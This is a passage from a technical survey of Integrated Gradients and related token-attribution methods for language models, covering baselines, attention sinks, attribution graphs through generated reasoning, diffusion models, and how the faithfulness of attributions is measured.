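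The third option is the difference between two candidates' log probabilities. For single tokens a and b, the shared term cancels, so log p(a) − log p(b) = z_a − z_b. Suppose a prompt says that Dave is a lawyer and ends with "His personal interests include". With made-up numbers, "interests" might score 3.0 for "golf" and 2.9 for "guitar", because it makes any hobby likely, while "lawyer" scores 0.8 for "golf" and 0.1 for "guitar". "Interests" ranks far above "lawyer" for "golf" alone, but the order reverses for the difference between "golf" and "guitar", where "interests" scores 0.1 and "lawyer" scores 0.7.

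In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used the difference between a preferred and an undesirable answer as the target for IG. They used the influential tokens IG found to build a correction to the model's internal activations, a technique called steering. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 47.37 percent when steered this way, compared with 45.29 percent when the target was a single answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 59.85 and 57.02 percent.

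### A row of scores for every output token

Explaining each output token separately produces a table with one row per output token and one column per prompt token. Captum, an open-source Python library of attribution methods, returns both this table and a single list of scores for the whole answer. Its tutorial uses a Llama 2 chat model and the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". With 18 prompt tokens and 15 output tokens, the table has 270 scores.

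The rows can show effects that partly cancel in the score for the whole answer. For example, the tutorial used a removal method to replace "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and found that "Palm Coast" made "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely.

IG is the only gradient-based method that Captum supports for language models. The user wraps the model's embedding layer in one function and passes the prompt and a target text to another, which returns the scores. Each feature has to be a single token, so the user can't score the city's two-word name as one feature, or even the word "Palm", which the tokenizer splits into two pieces.

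The target can be any text, including text the model did not write. In the tutorial, the model's own continuation began "travel, golf, and hiking", but the target for IG was "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The scores therefore explain how strongly the prompt supports the target text. IG ranked "lives" as the most important token, though a reader would probably have expected "interests" or "lawyer". The tutorial does not test whether this ranking is correct.

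Inseq, a Python library built for generated text, produces the same kind of table. It can also score earlier output tokens and attribute the difference between two candidate tokens.

Computing the full table with m steps and n output tokens takes m × n backward passes, so a 500-token answer with 50 steps takes 25,000. Computing a single score per prompt token for the whole answer takes only m passes, because the sum of the log-probabilities is one number. Researchers save computation by using few steps. Nguyen and colleagues used only 5 for their text models, and needed about 96 seconds to process 50 TruthfulQA questions, including the time to construct the steering correction. Five steps are far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report a completeness error.

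### Early tokens and the zero baseline

GPT-style models have no trained token for missing information. *Jacobian Scopes* uses an all-zero baseline for them and reports that it distorts IG's scores.

The distortion comes from attention sinks. Each attention head's weights must sum to 1 over the tokens it can read, and trained models tend to put much of this weight on the first few tokens even when those tokens are irrelevant. In an example where the model predicts "liberal", the gradient at the real text attributes the prediction to "Columbia", but IG gives most of the score to tokens at the start. About 1 percent of the way from the baseline to the text, the gradients are very large and fall off roughly exponentially from the first token onward. Further along, function words such as "and" often have the largest gradients.

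*Jacobian Scopes* also compares IG with other methods on six models. One task is LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a story passage. The test removes the 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with the highest scores and averages the change in the correct word's log-probability, so a more negative number is better. The main runs replace the removed tokens with zeros, and a second set replaces them with padding:

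| LAMBADA | Zeros: random | Gradient × input | IG | Padding: random | Gradient × input | IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.28 | −1.19 | −0.41 | −1.61 | −1.36 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −1.12 | −0.69 | −0.34 | −1.32 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.72 | −1.71 | −0.51 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.54 | −1.81 | −1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −1.56 | −0.69 | −0.63 | −0.80 | −0.81 |
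| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.70 | −1.50 | −0.25 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

IG does clearly worse than gradient times input on the LLaMA models, whatever the test uses to replace the removed tokens. On the Qwen models, the two methods are practically equal. On the Gemma models, IG does worse except when padding replaces the removed tokens, but with padding, every method does little better than random removal on Gemma-3 1B.

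The second task is German-to-English translation, where the model predicts the last word of the English sentence. IG had the best result of all methods on Gemma-3 4B (−1.34, against −1.17 for gradient times input), but only with zeros as the replacement. The paper concludes that IG "performs poorly for LLMs". Its results support this for LLaMA but not for Qwen.

### Is the baseline or the norm to blame?

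*Jacobian Scopes* makes another unusual choice in this test, besides the zero baseline. It scores each token by the Euclidean length, or norm, of the token's list of IG scores instead of adding them. The norm is never negative, so positive and negative contributions within a token cannot cancel, and the token scores no longer satisfy completeness.

There is a specific reason to suspect the norm near a zero baseline. LLaMA, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer, so that layer responds to the vector's direction and hardly at all to its length. Consider a token with the embedding (3, 4) and an output that depends only on direction:

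g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²)

The output is 0.6 everywhere on the line from zero to (3, 4), apart from zero itself, where g is undefined. Moving along the line changes nothing, so a sensible score is 0. At position α, the gradient is (0.128/α, −0.096/α), which becomes very large near the baseline. Multiplying by 3 and 4 gives 0.384/α and −0.384/α. With the 20 evenly spaced points that the paper uses, from 0.05 to 1, the average of 1/α is about 3.6, so:

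| | x₁ | x₂ | Signed sum | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 | 0.54 |
| IG, 20 points | 1.38 | −1.38 | 0 | 1.95 |

Both methods give the correct signed sum but the wrong norm, and the points near the baseline make the norm more than three times as large for IG.

This calculation shows how norms could inflate IG's scores, but not that they do so in LLaMA. Real models also pass the unscaled embedding to later layers, where its length does matter. The norm can't be the whole explanation, because gradient times input uses the same norm in these tests and does well. The points between the baseline and the text must also contribute. Qwen's results show that IG doesn't always fall behind, even with both a zero baseline and a norm. Running IG with signed sums from the same baseline, and with norms from a different baseline, would separate the two causes,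 but *Jacobian Scopes* reports neither test.

### More favourable results

Two other studies are more positive about IG. In *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, Datta, Wang and colleagues applied it to prompts that teach a task through examples. They report that IG reliably captures how much each example influences the prediction, and that later examples generally score higher. Methods that don't use gradients show the same trend. Agreement on a trend is weaker evidence than agreement on individual scores, since two methods can both score later examples higher and still give different examples the highest score.

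This result and the pile-up on early tokens could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. A sink mainly affects the first few tokens of the prompt, which often belong to an instruction or a template, while an example's score combines many tokens. Datta and colleagues also find that applying IG faithfully depends on the prompt's format.

Nguyen and colleagues compared IG with two other gradient methods as a way to choose tokens for steering. One was the plain gradient, and the other was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. The tests covered truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (ToxiGen) and reliance on a given passage (FaithEval). For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy after steering was:

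| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | FaithEval | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| Random choice | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| IG | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

IG has the best average, though SmoothGrad is slightly ahead on FaithEval. However, accuracy after steering is an indirect test of attribution. Choosing tokens at random gives 28 percent of IG's improvement, so part of the gain comes from the steering procedure itself. The comparison leaves out gradient times input, which is IG's closest competitor in *Jacobian Scopes*.

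In a more direct check, the same paper removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures the model's preference for the good answer over the bad one. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, removing tokens with positive scores weakened this preference, and removing tokens with negative scores strengthened it. The signs of the scores were therefore informative, and taking a norm would have discarded them.

The two studies that report detailed comparisons differ in almost every choice:

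| | *Jacobian Scopes* | Nguyen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models compared | LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, 1 to 4 billion parameters | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Number attributed | Logit of one token | Log-probability difference between two answers |
| Score per token | Norm | Signed sum |
| Steps | 20 | 5 |
| Test | Change in log-probability after removing tokens | Accuracy after steering |
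| IG against a competitor | −0.69 against −1.12 for gradient × input (LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA) | 59.75 against 58.17 for SmoothGrad |

The conflict could therefore come from differences in the models, the target, the way of scoring tokens or the test. The LLaMA-3.2 results are a good reason not to combine a zero baseline with norms. They are much weaker evidence about IG with signed sums and a contrast between two answers.

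### Prompt words that act through earlier output

A model that reasons in writing often uses its prompt only once. For example, given the prompt "Ann has 3 apples. Ben has 4 apples. What is twice their total?", a model might write "3 + 4 = 7" and then "Twice 7 is 14". To write the last step, it uses the 7 from its own output and hardly needs the sentence about Ben, although changing that sentence would have changed the answer.

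An attribution for "14" with the earlier output held in place measures only the prompt's direct effect. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that existing methods compute these direct scores and add them up over the output tokens of interest, discarding every effect that passes through earlier output. Their method, CAGE, keeps these effects:

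1. Use IG or another method to score every generated token or sentence against everything before it, including earlier output.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide each row by its sum. Each row is now a set of shares that add up to 1.
3. For each piece of output, take the share that goes to earlier output and pass it back to the prompt, according to where that earlier output got its own shares.

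With made-up shares for the apples problem:

| | Ann's apples | Ben's apples | Question | "3 + 4 = 7" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares for "3 + 4 = 7" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |
| Direct shares for "Twice 7 is 14" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| After CAGE | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.42 | – |

Ben's sentence has no direct share in the answer, but it gets an indirect share of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 through the first line of working. The prompt's shares again add up to 1.

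For longer chains, let A be the square matrix of all the shares, with zeros in the rows for the prompt. The total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct effects, A² covers effects through one intermediate piece of output, A³ covers effects through two, and so on. The series ends because output can only depend on what came before it. Walker and Ewetz also print a sum for a single output token that, read literally, stops at A². It would miss longer chains, so the matrix formula is the one to use.

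CAGE gives up some of IG's properties. The shares have no units, so an output token that the context barely affects has the same total as one that the context determines completely. Step 2 removes the negative scores, which discards evidence against an output. CAGE also doesn't rerun the model with a different prompt to see what intermediate steps it would have written. CAGE assumes that influence multiplies along the chain, which simplifies how a network behaves.

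### What CAGE gains with IG

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by having them repeat facts from a list, answer questions that need several facts, and solve arithmetic problems. For IG, they used 20 steps and an end-of-sequence token as the baseline, and averaged the token scores into sentence scores.

They used two kinds of test. Coverage applies to the arithmetic problems, into which they inserted irrelevant sentences. It is the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the attribution is between half and one and a half times an equal split among the relevant sentences. The deletion test replaces prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures the area under the curve of the output's probability. Lower is better. The table gives the arithmetic results for IG and, on deletion, for a removal method that scores each sentence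 by replacing it with end-of-sequence tokens:

| Model | Coverage: IG | IG + CAGE | Deletion: IG | IG + CAGE | Deletion: removal | Removal + CAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.257 | 0.229 | 0.289 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.310 | 0.297 | 0.238 | 0.184 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

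CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons across all five scoring methods, by 40 percent on average. But with IG, coverage rose on two models and fell slightly on the other two.

An attribution can also get high coverage without explaining anything. In one of the paper's examples, only the odd-numbered sentences are relevant. If such a prompt has five sentences, an attribution that scores them all equally gives each one 0.2. An equal split among the three relevant sentences would give each 0.33, and 0.2 is more than half of that, so coverage reaches its maximum of 1. Passing scores back through several sentences tends to even them out, which could raise coverage by itself.

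The deletion results are stronger evidence, because CAGE improved the scores in all 120 comparisons over the three tasks. On arithmetic, it improved IG by only 4 percent on three models and 11 percent on Llama 3 3B, but it improved the removal method by 21 to 26 percent. With CAGE, the removal method scores better than IG on every model in the table. However, the deletion test favours the removal method, because the test and the method both replace whole sentences with the same token.

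That token may also be a poor baseline for IG. *Jacobian Scopes* avoids end-of-sequence tokens as fillers where it can, because they may act as attention sinks. If this one does, IG's direct scores would be distorted before CAGE passes them along the chain.

### Diffusion models and the mask

Masked diffusion language models do have a token for missing information. They generate text by starting with masks and replacing them with words over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. During training, each token is masked with a probability anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model learns to restore the masked tokens. It is therefore trained on texts with few masks, many masks or only masks.

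*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that this training gives the model a learned representation of "no information at this position". Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, uses that representation as the baseline for attributing generated text to the prompt. The argument applies to any method that needs a baseline, including IG and leave-one-out. It is stronger than the case for using the mask as a baseline in BERT, because BERT's training hides only a small part of each text.

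*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies IG to DiffuGPT-M, a diffusion language model that other researchers adapted from GPT-2. The baseline masks the whole prompt and leaves the text generated so far in place. The target is the sum of the answer tokens' log-probabilities for logic puzzles, and a length-adjusted score based on those log-probabilities for two other tasks. By completeness, the attributions add up to the change in the target when the prompt replaces the masks.

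They compute these scores at different layers and at different points in the 64-step generation process. After the embedding layer, the prompt has already affected the model's activations at the positions of the generated text. Some of the total score therefore falls on those positions, so the prompt tokens' scores may not add up to the prompt's full effect.

In one experiment, Aswal and Hudelot used logic puzzles in which a chain of facts leads to one of two answers. They subtracted the IG scores for the wrong answer from those for the correct one. In the 286 puzzles that the model got right, the positive scores fell on the chain of relevant facts more often than they would by chance, and they grew towards the fact that contains the answer. This is encouraging, but the chain is what a good reasoner should use, so the result is partly evidence that the scores are plausible.

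In another experiment, the model judged whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it was strongly biased towards "yes". One possible explanation was that "yes" and "no" answers depend on the prompt at different depths in the network. The attribution scores did not support this, since they centred just above layer 7 of 24 for both answers.

A trained mask gives IG a baseline of a kind the model saw in training, but the points between the baseline and the input are still blends that never occur in training. Leave-one-out benefits more from a trained mask because it compares only the text with and without a mask, and the model was trained on both kinds of text.

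## How the faithfulness of an attribution is measured

Most of the results for IG, DIG and SIG come from tests that remove words from a text and measure how much the model's prediction changes. These tests are indirect because, as Zhao and Aletras (2023) point out in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, the true contribution of each word is not available to compare the scores with. Anyone with the weights can print every intermediate number in the network, but there is no agreed rule for turning those numbers into one score per word, and each attribution method is one proposed rule.

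Human annotations can't serve as the ground truth for attributions either, because models often reach their answers in ways no person would. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained BERT on a multiple-choice reading test, where it chose the right option 65.7 percent of the time. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer in 64.0 percent of cases. For many of these items, an attribution that gave the question almost no weight could be accurate, though an annotator would mark it as wrong.

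Another test is whether similar texts get similar scores. ExplainFooler, an attack on IG and LIME, changed fewer than 10 percent of a text's words on average and kept the predicted label, yet the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell by over 20 percent. Ju and colleagues object that the model may have reached the same label in a different way, in which case faithful scores should change.

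### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and log-odds

The usual approach is therefore to alter the text according to the scores and see what happens to the output. *Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets for explainable language models. Let ŷ be the class that the model predicts for a text x, and p(ŷ | x) its probability. For N texts:

Comprehensiveness = (1/N) × Σ [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without its top words)]

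Sufficiency = (1/N) × Σ [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | only the top words of x)]

Log-odds = (1/N) × Σ log [p(ŷ | x with its top words masked) / p(ŷ | x)]

Take the earlier review, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", with a 0.93 probability of being positive. It has nine words, so the top 20 percent is about two. Suppose an attribution ranks "superb" and "acting" highest, and the model gives these (made-up) outputs:

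| Text given to the model | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- |
| The whole review | 0.93 |
| "The plot is thin but the is" | 0.31 |
| "acting superb" | 0.96 |
| The review with padding in place of "acting" and "superb" | 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.93 − 0.31 = 0.62. Sufficiency is 0.93 − 0.96 = −0.03, which is better than zero because keeping only the two words also removes "thin". The log-odds score is log(0.40/0.93) = −0.84.

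The log-odds score is more sensitive to extreme cases than the fall in probability is. If masking lowered the probability to 0.01, the score would be −4.5, and at 0.001 it would be −6.8, but the fall in probability would be almost the same (0.920 and 0.929). A few texts on which the probability falls close to zero can therefore dominate the average score. Despite its name, the score uses a ratio of probabilities, not of odds.

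Papers use different conventions, which readers need to check before comparing numbers. Sanyal and Ren print the comprehensiveness formula with the two probabilities swapped, but their tables follow the version above, and they treat higher values as better. Zhao and Aletras subtract the fall in probability from 1 when they compute sufficiency, so higher sufficiency is better in their tests. Higher sufficiency is also better in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, but so is lower comprehensiveness. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses much the same two tests but calls them "disruption" and "recovery".

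Methods also differ in how they remove words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* sets their embeddings to zero. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations insert a baseline token, which keeps the length of the text stable. In the made-up example, deleting the words gives 0.31 and replacing them with padding gives 0.40, so the same attribution gets different results.

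### Texts with words removed are unlike training data

Like removal methods, these tests can produce broken sentences such as "The plot is thin but the is", which may themselves change the output. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) adds that the output on unfamiliar text depends partly on the model's prior and the random seed used in training, which users don't want an explanation to describe. Its remedy, Counterfactual Training, includes altered texts in the training data. This isn't guaranteed to remove the influence of the prior and the seed. It also produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain one already in use.

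Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, leave the model alone and replace the words with fluent alternatives. A second language model, the editor, writes them:

1. To train the editor, hide 5 to 50 percent of the tokens in each text, and have it restore the text from the remaining tokens and the label.
2. To test an attribution, hide the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores.
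3. Give the editor the gapped text and the label that the tested model considered second most likely, and let it fill the gaps.
4. If the tested model's prediction doesn't flip, hide another 10 percent and repeat, up to 50 percent.

An attribution scores well if the editor can flip the prediction by rewriting only a few tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used three editors and two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They fine-tuned one version on each classification task and used the other, a general instruction-tuned model, off the shelf.

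An altered text counted as out of distribution if the tested model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99 percent of the original texts. For the instruction-tuned model on film-review sentences, this was true of 93 to 99 percent of the texts with mask tokens, but only 1 to 11 percent of the editors' texts. For texts with words deleted, the share ranged from 20 to 81 percent, depending on which attribution method had chosen the words. Deletion tests on this model therefore don't compare the methods fairly, because removing the words that some methods choose damages the text more.

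For the fine-tuned model, the figure never exceeded 2.3 percent, whatever replaced the words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to corrupted text. Another possibility is that a fine-tuned model's likelihoods are a poor way to detect odd text.

The table gives the average percentage of tokens hidden, over 200 texts per dataset and all three editors. Lower is better.

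| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm (sum of absolute values) | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient norm (Euclidean) | 33.9 | 31.3 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Erasure (one token set to zero) | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
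| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| IG | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned model, simple gradient norms are best for film reviews, and erasure is best for AG-News, a set of news articles. The differences shrink on the instruction-tuned model, where no method reliably beats a random choice on AG-News.

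IG is no better than random in five of the six columns. This is weak evidence against IG, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran it with a zero baseline and only five steps. To explain the difference between two labels, they also divided each label's scores by their norm before subtracting. IG is linear, so the scores should be subtracted directly, and dividing first can change the ranking. If two words score (8, 6) for the predicted label and (1, 0) for the alternative, the plain difference is (7, 6), and the first word ranks higher. After normalising, the difference is (−0.2, 0.6), and the second word does. Of the other methods in the table, they normalised only KernelSHAP's scores this way, and it also scored close to random on the fine-tuned model.

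The choice of editor hardly affected the ranking of the methods, even on the instruction-tuned model, where deletion, masking and other crude replacements gave rankings that correlated poorly. This is reassuring, though all three editors had the same kind of training. A harder problem is that the editor can add meaning. If "is" is hidden in "the film is good", the editor can write "isn't", which may flip the prediction although "is" contributed nothing. The test measures where a small change would reverse the prediction, which is not quite the same as measuring which words produced it.

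### Scores from different models

A faithfulness score also depends on the model. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) examine the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which extends comprehensiveness to every number of removed words. For a text of n words,

AOPC = (1/n) × Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without its i top-scored words)], for i = 1, …, n

Two perfect attributions can score differently when faithfulness is measured by removing inputs. For example, two linear models might each take four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Since every input is 1, the weights are the true contributions, and an attribution that reports them is perfect. Removing the inputs one after another, from the largest contribution down, lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. The second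 model's average is 0.90 because it relies on fewer inputs.

The highest possible score is also lower when one word can substitute for another. If a model outputs 0.7 when either of two words is present and adds 0.3 when either of two others is, no ranking can score above 0.6, because removing only one word of a pair doesn't change the output. The highest possible score varies just as much between real models. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second.

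Edin and colleagues correct for this with

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

where the limits come from all possible orders of removing that text's words. A 12-word text already has 479 million orders, so for longer texts they use beam search, which builds up the order word by word and keeps only the most promising candidates. Five candidates were enough on most datasets, and a 512-token text then took about ten minutes with BERT. AG-News required 1,000.

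Normalising often changed which model looked most faithful, but seldom changed which method did. For comprehensiveness, the rank correlation between results before and after normalising was 0.25 to 0.93 for models, depending on the dataset, and 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. Normalising can't change the ranking of methods on a single text, because they all share that text's limits. It changes the ranking over many texts only slightly, by giving some texts more weight than before.

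This criticism therefore mostly doesn't affect comparisons of IG, DIG and SIG on the same model, but it does undermine comparisons between models. For example, SIG has higher comprehensiveness for DistilBERT than for BERT on IMDB, but that doesn't mean it explains DistilBERT better.

### Tests that use the size of the scores

Comprehensiveness depends only on which words are in the top group. If "superb" and "acting" are both in it, an attribution that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that gives both 0.5. Zhao and Aletras designed two tests, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, that use the scores themselves. The tests set randomly chosen numbers in each word's embedding to zero instead of removing whole words. In Soft-NS, the soft version of sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90 percent of its numbers, and in Soft-NC, the soft version of comprehensiveness, it loses about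 90 percent.

If these tests work, they should usually score a real attribution higher than random scores for the same text. Soft-NC did so in 52.9 percent of cases, against 39.4 percent for ordinary comprehensiveness, and Soft-NS in 46.2 percent, against 34.9 percent for ordinary sufficiency. The soft tests did better than the ordinary ones, but chance would give 50 percent. Ties may explain some of the low rates, since the formulas turn every negative change into zero and a tie counts as a failure. Even so, these are poor results for tests meant to separate good attributions from slightly worse ones.

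The soft tests also have a bias of their own, which Huang and Chan (2026) correct in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. For GPT-style models, they describe a version of the tests that keeps or blanks whole tokens at random. Let D be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original text and for the altered text, and let D₀ be the same distance when every embedding is zero. Then

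Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Each token survives with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives every token 0.9 therefore keeps 90 percent of the text, and the output barely changes, whether or not the scores mean anything. Huang and Chan found this on IMDB reviews with a Llama model:

| Scores from | Words kept on average | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value zeroing (a removal method inside the network) | 8 | 0.032 |
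| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second. The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.81 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.3. For π = 0.6, the first method needs α = ½, which turns its scores into 0.9 and 0.3. The second method's scores already average 0.6. Both methods now keep the same amount of text, and they get the same result here because their scores are identical. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

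The correction changes the ranking substantially. On IMDB, random scores drop to last place on Soft-NS, and value zeroing rises from last place to one of the top two. Over five datasets and two models, Llama and Mistral, Grad-ELLM comes seventh of nine on Soft-NS, although it has the best average on Soft-NC for both models. For one of the models, that top rank depends on a single dataset of yes/no questions, where scores are several times larger than on the others, and without it Grad-ELLM would be fourth. IG clearly beats random scores on Soft-NS for both models, but on Soft-NC it beats them for only one and ties with them for the other, at 0.499.

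Most methods beat random scores on Soft-NS only when more than half of the text is kept. Huang and Chan don't know whether the model needs more context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Inputs with zeroed embeddings are also still unnatural. Researchers still use the uncorrected tests, for example in the main results of *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which introduces another attribution method for GPT-style models.

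### Does the test favour methods that resemble it?

A test that deletes words measures how important those words are, as an attribution method does. Ju and colleagues point out that when only one word is deleted, the test is identical to the leave-one-out attribution method. They argue that such a test measures how similar two attribution methods are, rather than how faithful either one is.

To demonstrate this, they compared leave-one-out by deletion with two other methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Marg averages the output over the words that BERT considers likely in its place. HEDGE scores a word or phrase by padding everything else. By changing how the test altered the text, Ju and colleagues could make any of the three win:

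| Test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete top words: fall in probability (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete top words: area under the curve (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace top words with BERT's guesses: fall in probability (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace top words with BERT's guesses: area under the curve (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
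| Pad unimportant words: AOPC variant (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
| Pad unimportant words: area under the curve (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Faithfulness arguably makes sense only relative to a stated kind of change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an attribution as faithful for a given model, set of interventions and tolerance if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance. The interventions must also be valid, which for masking means that the model was trained on masked texts. Under this definition, it is not a flaw that leave-one-out does well when the test deletes words, because the user asked about the effect of deleting words, and leave-one-out measures that. However, no method is "the most faithful" without further qualification, and a method that does well on deletion may not do well on replacement.

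The resemblance is also incomplete, because the tests usually remove several words together. If either of two words is enough to support the prediction, leave-one-out misses both, so a test that follows its ranking may leave them in place and show no effect. In the table, leave-one-out and Marg both beat HEDGE whether the test deletes or replaces the top words, which is more convincing than a win on one test.

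The objection applies directly to SIG, whose exact word scores are leave-one-out scores with a mask token. When SIG and IG both use the mask as the baseline, SIG leads by only 0.027 in average comprehensiveness across Enguehard's tests. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, leave-one-out led Marg by 0.064 when the test deleted words but trailed it by 0.013 when the test replaced them, so changing only how the test altered words shifted the gap by 0.077. Circularity could plausibly account for all of SIG's lead on comprehensiveness, though the comparison is rough because the methods and models differ.

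SIG's resemblance to the test is a less natural explanation for its advantage on sufficiency, because that test removes 80 percent of the words together, which is very different from removing one. If the resemblance were the only cause, the advantage should be smaller here. Instead it is slightly larger, with SIG averaging 0.165 and IG 0.205, where lower is better.

SIG's lead on comprehensiveness is far larger with padding as the baseline. Circularity is probably not the main reason, since switching IG to the mask baseline nearly closes the gap.

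A more informative experiment would run SIG, IG with a mask baseline and leave-one-out with deletion on the same texts, and test each by masking the top words, deleting them and replacing them with fluent text. If SIG led only when the test used masks, its lead would come from its resemblance to the test. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results give some reason to expect that resemblance is not the only cause. Their erasure method, leave-one-out with zeros, did well on the fine-tuned model's film reviews even though the test replaced words with fluent text. But their comparison of erasure with IG is unreliable because they used weak settings for IG.

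### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers can avoid the circle by building a model whose reliance on a word they already know. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* proposes a protocol of this kind. In outline, such a test works as follows:

1. Add an artificial word to some of the training texts, and set their labels so that the word determines the class.
2. Train a classifier on these texts together with ordinary ones.
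3. Check that it learned the rule. If a glowing review with the planted word comes out as negative, and the same review without it comes out as positive, the model relies on the word.
4. Run each attribution method on new texts that contain the word, and count how often the word ranks first.

In a 20-word text, a random ranking would put the planted word first 5 percent of the time. The researchers know the correct answer from how they made the data, so they don't need an attribution method as the standard. The check in step 3 removes a word, but the training data included texts with and without it, so both versions resemble what the model was trained on.

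The model must also be complex enough for the methods to give different scores. The contributions in Edin and colleagues' linear models are fully known, but gradient times input, leave-one-out and IG all recover them when the baseline is zero. A trained transformer is a harder test, but researchers know much less about what the right scores are. They know that the planted word should rank high, but not whether its score should be 0.5 or 0.8, or how the remaining words should rank. The model may also use the *absence* of the planted word as evidence for the other class, which scores for the words present can't show.

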